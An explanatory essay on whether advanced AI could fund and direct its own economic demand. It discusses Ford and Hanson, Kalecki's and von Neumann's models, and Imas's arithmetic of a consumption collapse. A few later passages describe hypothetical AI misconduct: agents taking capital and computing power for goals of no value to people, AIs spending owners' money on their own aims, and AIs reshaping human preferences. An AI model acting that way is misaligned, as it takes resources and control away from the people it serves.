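# Whether Advanced AI Could Fund and Direct Its Own Economic Demand, and How Far Economic Inertia Would Delay It

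## What it would mean for AI to create its own demand

In forecasts of an economy run by artificial intelligence (AI), machines do most of the work people now do for wages. Such an economy would still need buyers for what the machines make, and most people buy things out of their wages. It would also need someone to pay for the data centres, chips and robots in the years before they bring in revenue. Some economists and investors think machines, their owners and financiers could supply both the spending and the funding. Others think the forecasters take both for granted, or that households, firms and institutions will change too slowly for these problems to arise soon.

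The former US labour secretary Robert Reich (2026), in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, asked where consumer demand will come from as jobs disappear and the middle class shrinks. The economist Alex Imas illustrates the same worry in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an imaginary island of 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten of each a day. Once machines catch all the fish and pick all the coconuts, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so nobody has a reason to build another machine. Imas does not expect a real economy to shrink like this, partly because the owners in his example want only fish and coconuts. If they also wanted life-extension treatments, or simply more machines, their demand would keep production going, though that alone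 would not feed the workers.

The worry about funding leads to the circularity objection, which is that a forecast assumes AI will be funded by income or spending that only the finished AI could generate. A forecast is circular if, for example, it assumes that households will buy AI's output with dividends from AI companies that earn nothing until households buy that output. Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, recounts a real example. In 2019 an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, how the company would make money. Altman said he had no idea, and that OpenAI had told investors it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return.

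OpenAI found customers before it had any such system, and Merchant cites the company's own figure of $3.4 billion in annualised revenue for 2024. That weakens the objection, since investors in any long project pay first and collect later, and income earned along the way removes the circularity. But costs have grown too. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek said that the resources spent on training the leading systems had roughly tripled every year for about 15 years. In his view, as of April 2026, the systems were not paying for themselves and depended on investors, whose mood can change.

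Economic inertia is the delay between a technology becoming usable and the economy reorganising around it. People who argue from inertia accept that AI may work but doubt that it will change the economy as soon as others predict. The trading firm Citadel Securities, quoted in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), complained that commentators see AI speeding up its own improvement and assume that its use in the economy will speed up in the same way. On this view, slow institutions rule out both explosive growth and sudden job losses. Korinek expects a "medium delay". He points out that a skilled workforce makes a new technology easier to adopt, and that AI might at some point be that workforce and install itself.

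### Four questions

People on both sides often argue about several things at once. It helps to keep these apart:

- Can an economy keep going on machine demand? Machine demand means purchases of energy, chips, robots and services made to run or expand AI systems, whoever signs for them.
- Who funds AI before it pays? AI would be self-funding once the income its systems earned covered the cost of running, replacing and expanding them. Until then the money has to come from investors, lenders, governments or the owners' other businesses.
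- Who decides what to buy: the owners of the machines, the managers of firms, or AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as buying and selling with little human direction?
- How long does the change take?

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Even if machines trading with machines could sustain an economy indefinitely, investors might lose patience before anyone had built it. Korinek agreed with his interviewer that the AI market could collapse even while the technology was on course to transform the economy. Investors can also fund data centres across a country while too few customers buy their services and a human manager approves every order.

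AI could also control purchases without supplying the money for them. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional investment memo dated June 2028, describes such a case. Brady (2026), in *Fortune*, described its premise as AI that proves "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". In the story, AI agents shop for every connected consumer by 2027, searching constantly for lower prices. They spend their users' money, which shrinks as white-collar workers lose their jobs. Adoption in this scenario is very fast and ends in a slump, but a slow transition could also end in a slump, or in a thriving machine economy that arrives several decades late.

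The answers do affect one another. The longer customers take to arrive, the more money someone has to put up in the meantime, so anyone who expects strong inertia has to explain where several more years of funding would come from, or accept that the building will slow.

### What counts as demand

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what an economy produces in a given period. Statisticians can measure it by adding up final demand, which is spending on goods and services that nobody uses up in making other goods within the period:

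GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + (exports − imports)

Intermediate demand is the rest, meaning purchases that a producer uses up in making something else. *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a chapter of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's handbook, gives the example of tyres fitted to a new car. The price of the car already includes the tyres, so adding the tyre maker's sales to the car maker's would count them twice. In 2007 the gross output of all US industries, which includes intermediate sales, was $26.2 trillion, while GDP, which leaves them out, was $14.5 trillion.

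This example follows one year's purchases in a tiny economy with an electricity company, a chipmaker, a data centre and a firm that sells tax advice.

| Purchase | Value | Place in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre buys electricity | $20 | Intermediate, no separate entry |
| Data centre buys chips that last several years | $50 | Investment |
| Tax firm buys computing from the data centre | $60 | Intermediate, no separate entry |
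| Households buy tax advice | $100 | Consumption |
| Government buys computing from the data centre | $10 | Government purchases |
| Chipmaker buys parts from abroad | $15 | Imports, subtracted |

GDP is $100 + $50 + $10 − $15, or $145. Adding up what each firm contributes beyond its inputs gives the same total: $20 at the electricity company, $35 at the chipmaker, $50 at the data centre and $40 at the tax firm.

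The electricity and the chips are both machine demand, but only the chips are counted separately in GDP. The electricity is counted within the price of the tax advice and of the government's computing. If households stop buying tax advice, the tax firm closes and its $60 order for computing disappears. The order for chips survives only if the data centre's owner expects some other use for them, such as designing and making more chips. Under the definition of GDP, an economy could consist mostly of such investment. The writer Martin Ford and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about whether such an economy could last without people as the final buyers.

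BEA counts software and research as investment, which would include much of the cost of developing an AI model. Investment also includes replacing worn-out equipment, so a fleet of machines that used all its output to replace itself would show a large GDP, but its net domestic product, which deducts the wear, would be zero. Every asset must also have an owner under the international rules that the handbook follows. When an AI agent orders chips today, statisticians record a purchase by the company or person behind it, and the income from the agent's work also belongs to that company or person.

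### Whether income turns into spending

Citrini Research calls the output of its fictional boom "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but never circulates. In its scenario, one cluster of chips in North Dakota replaces 10,000 office workers in Manhattan, but the machines spend nothing on discretionary goods. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, answered that Ghost GDP does not exist, because every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. If workers' share of that income falls from 56% to 46%, the difference goes to the owners of capital, who consume some of it and save the rest, and their savings finance investment. That investment is also demand, as are the hundreds of billions of dollars that the large cloud companies are putting into data centres.

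This is correct as accounting, and "Ghost GDP" is a poor name for the problem. But the accounts balance in a depression as well as in a boom. For example, when goods go unsold, statisticians count the increase in a firm's stocks as investment, as though the firm had bought its own output. The identity therefore holds that year whether or not a willing customer exists. What happens next depends on whether the firm keeps producing.

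Albrecht's reply comes close to Say's law, the claim that producing goods creates the income to buy them, so a lasting general shortage of demand is impossible. John Maynard Keynes objected in the 1930s that people don't have to spend the income they earn. If people want to save more than firms want to invest, some goods go unsold. Firms then cut production, and incomes fall until people save only as much as firms invest.

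The classical answer is that unspent savings push down interest rates, and cheaper borrowing leads firms to invest more. Albrecht adds that falling prices attract buyers. Imas accepts that interest rates would turn the savings into investment in an economy without frictions, but they may hit a floor near zero before firms have taken up all the savings. Firms also need to expect customers before they invest. Albrecht quotes Steinberg, another critic of the Citrini memo, who says that investing in AI only makes sense if there is income to buy what the AI generates. That is a good argument against an investment boom coexisting with a permanent collapse in the rest of the economy. It gives less reason to think the boom would last, because it could end once investors stopped expecting that income.

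How much demand is at stake depends on who receives the income. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, is about two-thirds of output according to Korinek's interview with Clearer Thinking and 56% according to the Citrini memo. Such figures depend on how economists count self-employment income and depreciation. The marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends on consumption, tends to be lower for the rich, who have already met more of their wants.

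Imas assumes, for illustration, that workers consume 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners consume 20 cents. With a labour share of 60%, an extra dollar of national income leads to 62 cents of consumption (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). With a labour share of 5%, it leads to 23.5 cents. Other spending, chiefly investment, would then have to absorb 76.5 cents of each extra dollar, up from 38. In some economists' models it fails to do so and weak consumption reduces output, but this arithmetic alone isn't enough to tell whether that would happen.

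Korinek's position lies between Say's and Keynes's. He argues that in the long run an economy produces whatever the people with the income want, so factories and services would shift from serving ordinary households towards serving "the multi-trillionaires". That shift would take time, and there might be a recession in the meantime. He also accepts that productivity gains might come first and make the shortfall in demand milder.

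### Invention and diffusion

How long that interval lasts depends partly on what people mean by the arrival of a technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish between invention, innovation (turning the invention into products) and diffusion (its spread among possible users). In an example from Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, creating a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and the tool's adoption by large numbers of law firms is diffusion. In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects only "on the timescale of decades", which would be similar to the adoption lags of earlier technologies.

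A better model does not by itself shorten the last stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast of slow effects would hold even if AI's abilities kept improving rapidly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. Users have to learn new habits, and organisations and laws have to change, which often requires many parties to agree. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

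One of their own examples is more ambiguous. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users had tried them. OpenAI then made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose sharply. Habit had held people back, and a product change got round it without users having to learn anything. It is harder for a product change to get round the need to rewrite a law or reorganise a hospital.

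Inertia also slows some buyers more than others. Korinek reports that many companies outside the technology sector are struggling to find productive uses for AI, while the cloud companies have kept ordering chips. Machine demand can grow before AI is widely adopted because a handful of firms can decide to build. The revenue meant to repay those firms depends on all the other firms and households, so it cannot grow early in the same way.

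### What "post-scarcity" leaves scarce

Economists call a good scarce if its price is above zero, and by that standard AI would not abolish scarcity. Imas notes that even if labour cost nothing, production would still require energy, land, raw materials and computing equipment, which are all physically limited. Buyers and incomes would therefore still matter in the "post-scarcity" economy that some forecasts predict, even though the term can suggest that everything will be free.

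Suppose a product costs $100 to make, of which $60 goes to wages and $40 to other inputs, such as electricity and land. If labour became free, the cost would fall to $40. It may then rise again, because the owners of data centres and robot factories would be bidding for the same electricity and land.

Artificial light is an example of past abundance. Lighting a home in 1800 cost a day's wage, Imas writes, and by the 1990s the real price had fallen by a factor of 40,000. Light became so cheap that people hardly think about the cost, and lighting shrank to a tiny part of the economy as they spent their money on other things. But those people still had incomes, and a household that has lost its whole income cannot pay $40 any more than it could pay $100, unless it owns some of the machines or receives a transfer from someone who does. The $40 becomes income for the owners of power stations,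 land and chips.

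## Whether the final buyer has to be a person

In his 2009 book *The Lights in the Tunnel*, Martin Ford argued that an economy without workers would run out of customers. He compared selling $50 mobile phones to two billionaires with selling them to a thousand ordinary people. The billionaires have far more money, but neither will buy 40 phones. Ford expected automation to take away most people's wages and so shrink the mass market, until even the owners of the machines lost their fortunes.

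Hanson (2009), in *Take both econ tech seriously*, agreed with Ford that machines might eventually do almost all jobs for less than a person needs to live on, but rejected Ford's economics. He argued that producers could then make what rich people want, and that innovation is as feasible in luxury goods as in mass-market ones. Income would not disappear either, because capital's share would rise as labour's fell.

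Ford replied that he was worried about the total, not the fractions. He described unemployment passing 15% and then 20%, households giving up on their mortgages, and consumption and investment falling together. Hanson conceded that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive, but said this did not imply falling production. Ford pointed to the recession of the time, in which US output had dropped well below its potential. That is a fair answer about the first few years, but Hanson had been writing about where the economy would settle afterwards.

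In his second book on the subject, Ford conceded that the economy might adapt through new industries that served only a super-wealthy elite, according to Hanson's review, *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015). Ford called this the most frightening scenario of all, but it is not a collapse. He also accepted that rising inequality since 1970 had not hurt US spending, but attributed this to household borrowing that could not last. Hanson thought the extra debt was too small to explain why spending held up. Hanson's own argument depends on rich people continuing to want more, and some economists' models drop that assumption.

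### Steel, fuel and robots

Ford also made a narrower argument about accounting on the discussion forum LessWrong. When General Motors buys steel, he wrote, the purchase adds nothing to GDP, and the steel counts only when someone buys the car. He thought the same was true of everything machines use up. Machines could be intermediate buyers, but a person had to buy the end product. One commenter answered that a company or its managing director pays for a robot's fuel and supplies, and that a model that omits those payments will predict a collapse that need not happen.

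Ford was right about the steel and fuel, which are intermediate demand, but wrong about the machines. A robot that will work for several years is an investment, like a data centre's chips, so it counts in GDP even if no consumer ever buys anything it makes. The commenter was right that the fuel seller earns real revenue, even though GDP doesn't count it separately.

GDP could therefore grow on machine demand alone, but that growth would not necessarily benefit people. The economist Philip Trammell argues that general-purpose robots able to copy themselves could bring an explosion in either GDP or prosperity without an explosion in the other.

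Ford's better argument was that firms invest only because they expect consumers to buy something later. If households lose their incomes and firms know it, the orders for chips should stop too.

*Beyond AI Taking Jobs* (2025), an essay on a personal website, replies that consumers have so far been the main source of returns on investment but might not be the only possible one. Investment stops when it no longer earns a return, and the essay acknowledges that booms led by investment and government spending in the United States, the Soviet Union and China all ended. Its explanation is that new goods used to raise productivity through people. Cars, for example, made people more mobile, and those people went on to produce the next round of growth. An AI that could invent things and put them to use might take over that role, and purchases for AI would then keep earning a return. This is a guess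 about AI, and the three booms fit Ford's view at least as well.

### The king who turns a crank

Two centuries ago, economists were already arguing about whether machines would leave producers without customers. In 1817 David Ricardo wrote that if a nation's rents and profits stayed the same, it would not matter whether it had ten or twelve million inhabitants. In his *Nouveaux principes d'économie politique* of 1819, the Genevan economist Simonde de Sismondi wrote that, by Ricardo's reasoning, the only thing left to wish for was that the king, alone on the island, would turn a crank and have automata do all the work of England.

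The revolutionary and economist Rosa Luxemburg later wrote that England, and especially its first economic crisis, had prompted Sismondi's criticism. A follower of Ricardo attacked Sismondi's book in the *Edinburgh Review* within months. Sismondi answered with an essay on whether the power to consume necessarily grows with the power to produce. He thought it did not, because competition made firms produce more goods at lower cost without giving their workers the income to buy them.

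The king doesn't have this difficulty, because he owns the automata and can use whatever they make. His island is Hanson's economy of rich buyers reduced to a single buyer. The problem with it is that the rest of the English people are gone.

Around 1900 the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky went further, arguing that output could be sold even without most of the king's consumption. He imagined that machines had replaced every worker except one, who ran them all to make new machines and goods for the capitalists. Everything produced could still be sold, he argued. If the capitalists then consumed less, more iron and coal could be used to produce more iron and coal. The branches of industry would only have to grow in the right proportions, so that each produced what the others would use. Tugan-Baranovsky blamed crises on wrong proportions and denied that low consumption alone could cause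 one.

Luxemburg thought this absurd. In a reply to critics of her book *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), she compared such an economy to a merry-go-round turning in empty air. A capitalist expands when he sees a buyer with money, and she could not find buyers among workers and capitalists for an output that grew every year. She concluded that capitalism sells the extra output to buyers outside it, such as peasants and colonies. *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022) reads her as a theorist of too little investment, while others read her as a theorist of too little consumption. On the first reading, she was asking Ford's better question, which is what would make a firm expect the next order.

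The Polish economist Michał Kalecki judged the dispute in his essay "The Problem of Effective Demand with Tugan-Baranovsky and Rosa Luxemburg" (in the second volume of his collected works, Kalecki 1991). He saw nothing absurd in making machines to make more machines, since capitalists produce for profit and can profit from selling machines. But each firm decides for itself how much to invest, and nothing ensures that the total is enough. *Pieniądz i zagregowany popyt w polskiej ekonomii marksistowskiej* (2015), a Polish paper on money and demand in Marxist economics, gives a similar summary of his result, that private investment can drive a developed capitalist economy but that such an economy is prone to crashes.

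Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, gave the algebra. He split the economy into three departments, which make investment goods (I), consumer goods for capitalists (Cₖ) and consumer goods for workers (C_w). Workers spend all their wages, and there is no government or foreign trade. The workers who make wage goods buy back part of what they produce. The other two departments' workers buy the rest. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the shares of wages in the three departments, then:

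(1 − w₃) × C_w = w₁ × I + w₂ × Cₖ

For example, if wages are 60% of income in every department, and capitalists spend $20 on investment and $20 on their own consumption, the right-hand side is $24, so C_w is $60 and national income is $100. Profits are $40, the same amount the capitalists spent.

Now suppose machines replace all the workers. The wage shares fall to zero, and so does the output of wage goods. If capitalists keep spending $40, national income falls to $40 and profits stay at $40. As a group they gain nothing, because they lose as much in sales to workers as they save in wages. To bring income back to $100, they would have to raise their spending on investment and consumption to $100.

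Ford's collapse and Hanson's recovery both fit this equation. The economy collapses if owners keep spending what they spent before and recovers if they spend a good deal more, but nothing in the equation determines what the owners will want.

### A worked example with 100 robots

In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann published a model of an economy that expands by putting its output back into production. The model is a list of processes, each turning fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others over one period. Workers appear only through the food and other necessities they consume, which he treated as inputs like fodder or fuel. All income beyond those necessities is reinvested.

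Let process i use aᵢⱼ units of good j and produce bᵢⱼ units of it, and let xᵢ be the scale at which the process runs. The economy can grow by a factor α each period if, for every good j,

Σᵢ xᵢ bᵢⱼ ≥ α × Σᵢ xᵢ aᵢⱼ

In words, this period's output of each good has to cover next period's larger need for it. Von Neumann proved that α has a maximum. He also proved that prices exist at which no process earns more than the interest rate, and that the interest rate equals the growth rate.

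The mathematics allows the workers' necessities to be zero. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) starts from a similar idea, that firms maximise growth within environmental limits. Wages then sink to the minimum people need to survive and work, and to zero if machines outcompete them.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 robots, each robot needs one unit of energy a year. A robot assigned to energy production can produce four units a year, so 25 robots supply all 100. The other 75 each build 0.4 robots a year, for a total of 30, while ten robots wear out. The stock grows from 100 to 120, or by 20% a year, even though people consume nothing. If 25 of the builders serve human owners instead, only 50 are left to build, and the stock grows by 10%.

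| | No human consumption | Some human consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Robots producing energy | 25 | 25 |
| Robots building robots | 75 | 50 |
| Robots serving people | 0 | 25 |
| New robots in the year | 30 | 20 |
| Robots that wear out | 10 | 10 |
| Robots at the end of the year | 120 | 110 |
| Investment | $300 | $200 |
| Consumption | $0 | $100 |
| GDP | $300 | $300 |

The dollar figures assume that energy costs $1 a unit, so a robot producing energy brings in $4 a year. Building robots has to bring in the same amount, or owners would move their robots to whichever activity earned more. The 0.4 of a robot that each robot can build in a year is therefore worth $4, and a whole robot costs $10. Each robot earns $4 a year, uses $1 of energy and loses $1 of its value through wear. The remaining $2 is a 20% return on $10, which equals the growth rate, as von Neumann's theorem requires. An owner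 who reinvests all of it will have 20% more robots the next year.

This economy funds itself because every robot has a buyer who can afford a price that covers the cost of making it. GDP is the same in both columns, although people get $100 of services in one and none in the other. Each extra robot that serves people reduces the number of new robots by 0.4, and growth stops when half of the robots serve people.

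The example refutes the strongest version of the objection. An article on the website Resilience claims that capital cannot accumulate in the aggregate with no labour and no consumers, and that machines that made machines at no cost would create basically no value. In the example, capital accumulates without labour or consumers. The robots have value because making one uses energy and the time of other robots, which is a cost even when nobody earns a wage.

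But owners would not necessarily choose this outcome just because its numbers are consistent. Suppose they become nervous and order only 15 new robots, so that half of the builders stand idle. At unchanged prices, GDP falls to $150. After $100 of wear, owners receive $50 on robots worth $1,000, a return of 5%. This is as poor as they expected, but they would have earned 20% if they had ordered 30. Because the profit on each robot comes from other owners' orders, expectations of a slump can be self-fulfilling as easily as expectations of a boom. Kalecki's remark that capitalists do not invest as a class applies here.

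So Ford's claim that firms invest only for consumers is too strong, since a firm's customer can be another firm. But he was partly right, because people keep buying food in a recession, which gives investors some demand that doesn't depend on their own confidence. An economy made up entirely of investment lacks that steady demand.

An owner would also need a reason to reinvest forever. Reinvesting for a while makes sense because it allows more consumption later. After 50 years at 20% growth, the 100 robots would have become about 900,000, and an owner who had consumed nothing until then could live very well. But it makes no sense for an owner who wants only to consume to put off consumption indefinitely. Some people also want power, or a large company for its own sake, which could give them a reason to keep reinvesting.

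The example also doesn't explain how the economy gets started. It begins with 100 working robots and a complete set of suppliers, which somebody had to finance before they earned anything. It assumes, as von Neumann did, that land and raw materials are unlimited. Real growth at 20% a year would run into limits on both fairly soon. Even if a civilisation spread through space at a constant speed, its resources would grow at most with the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth eventually exceeds that.

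### Who would own the robots

If companies run by AI mostly traded with one another, sales to people would become a small part of the economy. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* predicts this for a badly managed transition. First companies lay off staff, then new firms turn to supplying AI, and government stimulus payments barely keep the consumer market steady while the rest of the economy grows. A few business owners do well for a time. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't last, because owning shares depends on other people agreeing that one owns them.

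The robot economy illustrates how fast people's share could shrink. Suppose people own 100 robots and spend half of their net profit, so their stock grows by 10% a year, while a group of AI-run companies owns another 100, pays nothing out and grows by 20%. People's share of all robots falls from half to 30% after ten years, 10% after 25 years and just over 1% after 50 years.

People would not be poor in this example, since they would own more than 11,000 robots after 50 years and their consumption would have grown in step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has similarly argued that a tiny share of an astronomical GDP could still be a fortune. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* disputes this, arguing that growth might be concentrated in virtual goods while food stayed scarce and other uses competed for the same land. A tiny share of income would then buy very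 little food. Demand for biofuels played a part in recent famines in a similar way.

Another condition is that people don't own the second group of companies. If human shareholders own a company, its retained profits belong to them, however little it sells to the public and however few people work there. Trade between companies takes nothing away from these shareholders. Their share falls if the companies belong to AIs or to nobody in particular, or if shareholders can no longer make managers pay them.

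A modest amount of capital already has no personal owners. For example, a foundation with no shareholders controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, though people sit on the foundation's board and human law fixes its purpose. A group of AI-run companies that held each other's shares would be stranger, and the faster growth in the example would matter only once such a group had substantial assets.

### Whether an AI can be a consumer

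The robots in the example want nothing, and their owners make all the decisions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that advanced AIs could themselves be a source of demand. A growing human population produces more and also buys more of nearly everything, and he expects the same of a growing population of AIs that can start companies and do research. A commenter objected that people can be final consumers because they want some things for reasons other than making more money later, and asked how an AI would do that.

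Byrnes answered with two thought experiments. In the first, AIs want films, cars and smartphones as people do, and nobody would worry about a lack of customers. In the second, they want to carry out ambitious projects, such as curing cancer or building paperclip factories across the galaxy. He says Jeff Bezos already spends about $2 billion a year on his rocket company, and argues that the economy would not collapse if everyone with spare cash bought rockets instead of films.

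The commenter replied that the answer depends on whose money is being spent. People can spend their own money on rockets without expecting any return. But if every listed company announced it would spend all its funds on rockets, banks and bondholders would revalue those companies, causing a crash. An AI that spent its owner's money on its own goals would have the same effect.

Byrnes regarded the distinction as a matter of accounting. In a slave economy, he suggested, the slaves' food would count as an input, like fuel for a tractor. If the law changed and the same people ate the same food as free labourers, the food would count as consumption and GDP would jump, though nothing else had changed.

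Byrnes has the stronger argument about production. An order for rocket parts gives a steelmaker the same amount of work whatever the buyer's motive. His comparison also shows how much the distinction between final and intermediate demand depends on legal status. The commenter is right about funding. Lenders provide money because they expect repayment, and they will stop once a company's AI starts spending it on paperclips. An AI's own wishes can support demand for as long as it has money that nobody else can reclaim.

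Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, wants economists to say whether the AIs in their models own capital. In standard models, profit is only a means to consumption by the people who receive it. Kulveit argues that this would no longer hold if AIs owned capital and had goals, and that their spending should then probably count as consumption. Under current international rules, however, corporations have no final consumption, so national accountants would record anything an AI bought through a company as an input or an investment, even if the AI wanted it for its own sake.

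*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a bad version of this. Below a certain level of alignment with people, AI agents take capital and computing power to pursue measures of success that have no value to anyone else, and they use up more than they give back. Measured activity booms while people lose control, which the paper calls a "Hollow Economy". The paper also allows for a "successor view", on which a shift from human to agent consumption could count as an improvement. Choosing between these descriptions requires deciding whether an AI's satisfaction matters, which GDP cannot show.

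In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, the LessWrong writer cousin_it (2026) thinks the worry about missing customers is a fallacy, because demand is not valuable in itself. Anyone with food can find eager demand by feeding it to lions, but the lions give nothing in return. An AI company does useful work in exchange for the energy it uses, so it is a better customer than a person with nothing to sell.

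This is a good reply to the idea that business owners will have to support a basic income to protect their sales. Owners who pay people to buy their goods are giving the goods away. They may have other reasons to do it, such as decency or fear of unrest. The reply is less convincing in a slump, when many machines stand idle and owners could make the extra goods at little cost.

For readers who still want the chain to end in a final good, cousin_it suggests growth. An AI company could produce and trade to gain more territory, then use it to produce more. A few humans might run some of these companies and nobody would run the others, but competition would make them all behave alike.

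That last step needs more support, because a faster-growing group can force a slower one to change only if it can take the slower one's land and energy, by outbidding it or by violence. In the robot example, a group that consumes nothing does outgrow one that consumes half its net profit, by a factor of about 2.4 in ten years, but owners with secure property could accept a falling share and carry on consuming. cousin_it expects no such security, and compares people to small animals that offer a factory owner twigs in exchange for the local water. The theory of comparative advantage implies that people would always have something to trade, but not that the price would be enough to live on.

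### What directing demand would involve

In *When AIs become consumers*, the media theorist Rushkoff (2025) describes an economy that he believes some technology billionaires have in mind. In it, trillions of AI agents replace the billions of human customers. The agents earn cryptocurrency by doing jobs for corporations and spend it on energy, memory and processing power. This is machine demand, but it doesn't sustain itself, because the corporations that hire the agents still need someone to sell to or a reason to expand. The agents also have little choice about what they buy, since they can't work without electricity.

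Directing demand means deciding what the economy makes. To do this, an AI would first need goals, meaning it could choose between, say, a chip factory and a hospital without being told which to prefer, and then stick to its choice. It would not have to be conscious. Its goals could also come from someone else, as when a shopping agent like those in the Citrini memo pursues its user's goal of a low price.

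An AI would also need to be able to spend money without a person approving each payment. A company can allow this by giving software access to a bank account. With cryptocurrency, whoever has the secret key can move the funds, so an AI could in principle control money without a bank agreeing to open an account for it.

An AI can control a purchase without legally owning what it buys. A seller of land or a power company signing a ten-year contract wants a buyer that a court can hold to the deal. The law does not treat an AI as a person, so a human or a company must be the legal party to the contract, with the AI acting on that party's behalf. That party can limit or withdraw the AI's authority. An AI with a secret key and no legal owner could buy computing time from a willing seller but would struggle to buy the data centre.

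Kulveit points out that legal title is less secure than it looks. A property right is often a row in a database that a state or company maintains, and it is worth something only while someone enforces it. Lawmakers could give AIs the right to own things. AIs that ran the databases and the police might also make it irrelevant who held title, though the problem would then no longer be mainly economic.

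AIs could direct spending without handling any money, by changing what people want to buy. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AIs to five-year-olds dealing with their parents. A child has preferences, but parents can usually change them, often just by explaining the consequences. If AIs could do the same to adults, people would still appear in every statistic as the final buyers, even though AIs had determined their preferences.

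For now, the simplest way for an AI to direct spending is by delegation. It can choose a company's suppliers, set its investment budget and decide which products to drop while the shareholders keep full legal ownership. How much the AI directs depends on how often the owners overrule it. Company law generally lets shareholders and directors accept every plan an AI proposes, and they may see little reason to look closely as long as the company pays dividends. Researchers have begun to test what agents do when given their own money to manage.

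## Models in which automation destroys consumer spending

In some economists' models, automation reduces output even though it increases the economy's capacity to produce. It moves income from workers to owners, who spend a smaller share of it, and investment does not make up the difference.

Many growth forecasts for AI leave out the effect of automation on consumer spending. They rely on Hulten's theorem, under which making an input cheaper raises output in proportion to the input's share of costs. If the labour in one sector accounts for 10% of GDP, AI that did the work for nothing would raise GDP by about 10%. Imas points out that economists usually apply the theorem to an economy that keeps producing at full capacity. That was reasonable when machines replaced telephone operators, because the operators could look for other work. If AI took over many sectors at once, displaced workers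 might find few other jobs available.

### How output could fall by half

To study that case, Imas assumes that firms produce only what people want to buy and let any spare machines stand idle. At first he leaves out investment, so output equals consumption:

Y = B + m × Y, which gives Y = B / (1 − m)

Y is output, B is baseline consumption, which doesn't depend on income, and m is the share of each extra dollar of national income that people consume. If labour receives 60% of income, and workers again consume 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners 20 cents, m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. He sets B at 38, so output is 38 / (1 − 0.62), or 100.

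AI then cuts prices by 30% and the labour share to 5%. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption, but only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. The loss of wages reduces m to 0.235. Output is now 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

The fall is so large because less of each dollar gets spent again. A dollar of baseline consumption becomes someone's income, and that person spends part of it, which becomes income for someone else. Each dollar of baseline consumption supported $2.63 of output before automation and supports $1.31 afterward. To keep output at 100, baseline consumption would have to double, to about 76.5.

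Satiation, the point at which people have as much as they want, explains only part of this result. At prices 30% lower, the money that used to buy 38 units would buy about 54. Even if people bought 54, output would still drop to 71, because nearly all income would go to owners who consume a fifth of it.

The model also does not specify who pays for the 40 units of baseline consumption. After automation, workers earn less than 3 of the 52 units. They can keep buying their share of the 40 only by running down their savings or borrowing from the owners, which might work for a year or two. The example is therefore more plausible as the start of a slump than as a permanent state.

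In a second version, Imas lets savings finance investment. Before automation, investment makes up 15 of every 100 units of output and consumption out of income makes up 62, which leaves 23 for baseline consumption. After automation, consumption out of income at an output of 100 would fall to 23.5, bringing total consumption to 46.5. Investment would have to rise to 53.5 to fill the gap, and Imas doubts that firms could find that many profitable projects. Interest rates would normally fall until enough projects became profitable, but he assumes that rates reach a floor first. If investment stays at 15% of output and baseline consumption at 23, output falls to 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37, the figure Imas gives. Adding investment makes the slump deeper because firms that sell less also invest less.

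### What would prevent the fall

Imas thinks these forces could slow AI-driven growth but probably would not make it negative. People may keep an advantage in work that depends on physical presence or personal trust, or where the law requires human judgment, so the labour share might fall much less. Governments would probably respond before GDP shrank. He favours a publicly owned sovereign wealth fund that would pay every citizen a dividend. Citizens could not sell their stakes, which would prevent them from losing the stakes to a scam or giving them up to pay an urgent bill.

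He also doubts that people run out of wants. Earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games, and AI might create new wants too. He gives artificial light as an example of satiation, but a reader commented on his essay that light use per person had grown about 13,000-fold as the price fell. If that is right, people kept wanting more light for a very long time, which weakens the example. But in an automated economy, new products would have to appeal to the owners, since workers would have little money to spend on them.

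His equation can be used to compare these remedies. Each row below makes one change to the economy in which output fell to 52.

| Change | Output |
|---|---|
| No change | 52 |
| The labour share falls to 40% instead of 5% | 77 |
| Baseline consumption rises to 57 instead of 40 | 75 |
| Transfers move 30% of national income from owners to workers | 72 |
| Transfers move 52% of national income from owners to workers | 100 |
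| Owners consume 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20 | 100 |
| Owners' savings finance 36.5 of investment | 100 |

Any one remedy would have to be enormous to restore output by itself, but a combination of modest ones can do it. A labour share of 40%, baseline consumption of 45 and transfers of 10% of national income also bring output back to 100. This supports Imas's view that a contraction needs several extreme conditions at once. A smaller shortfall is easy to produce, however, because with baseline consumption at 40, output drops below 100 as soon as the labour share falls under 57%.

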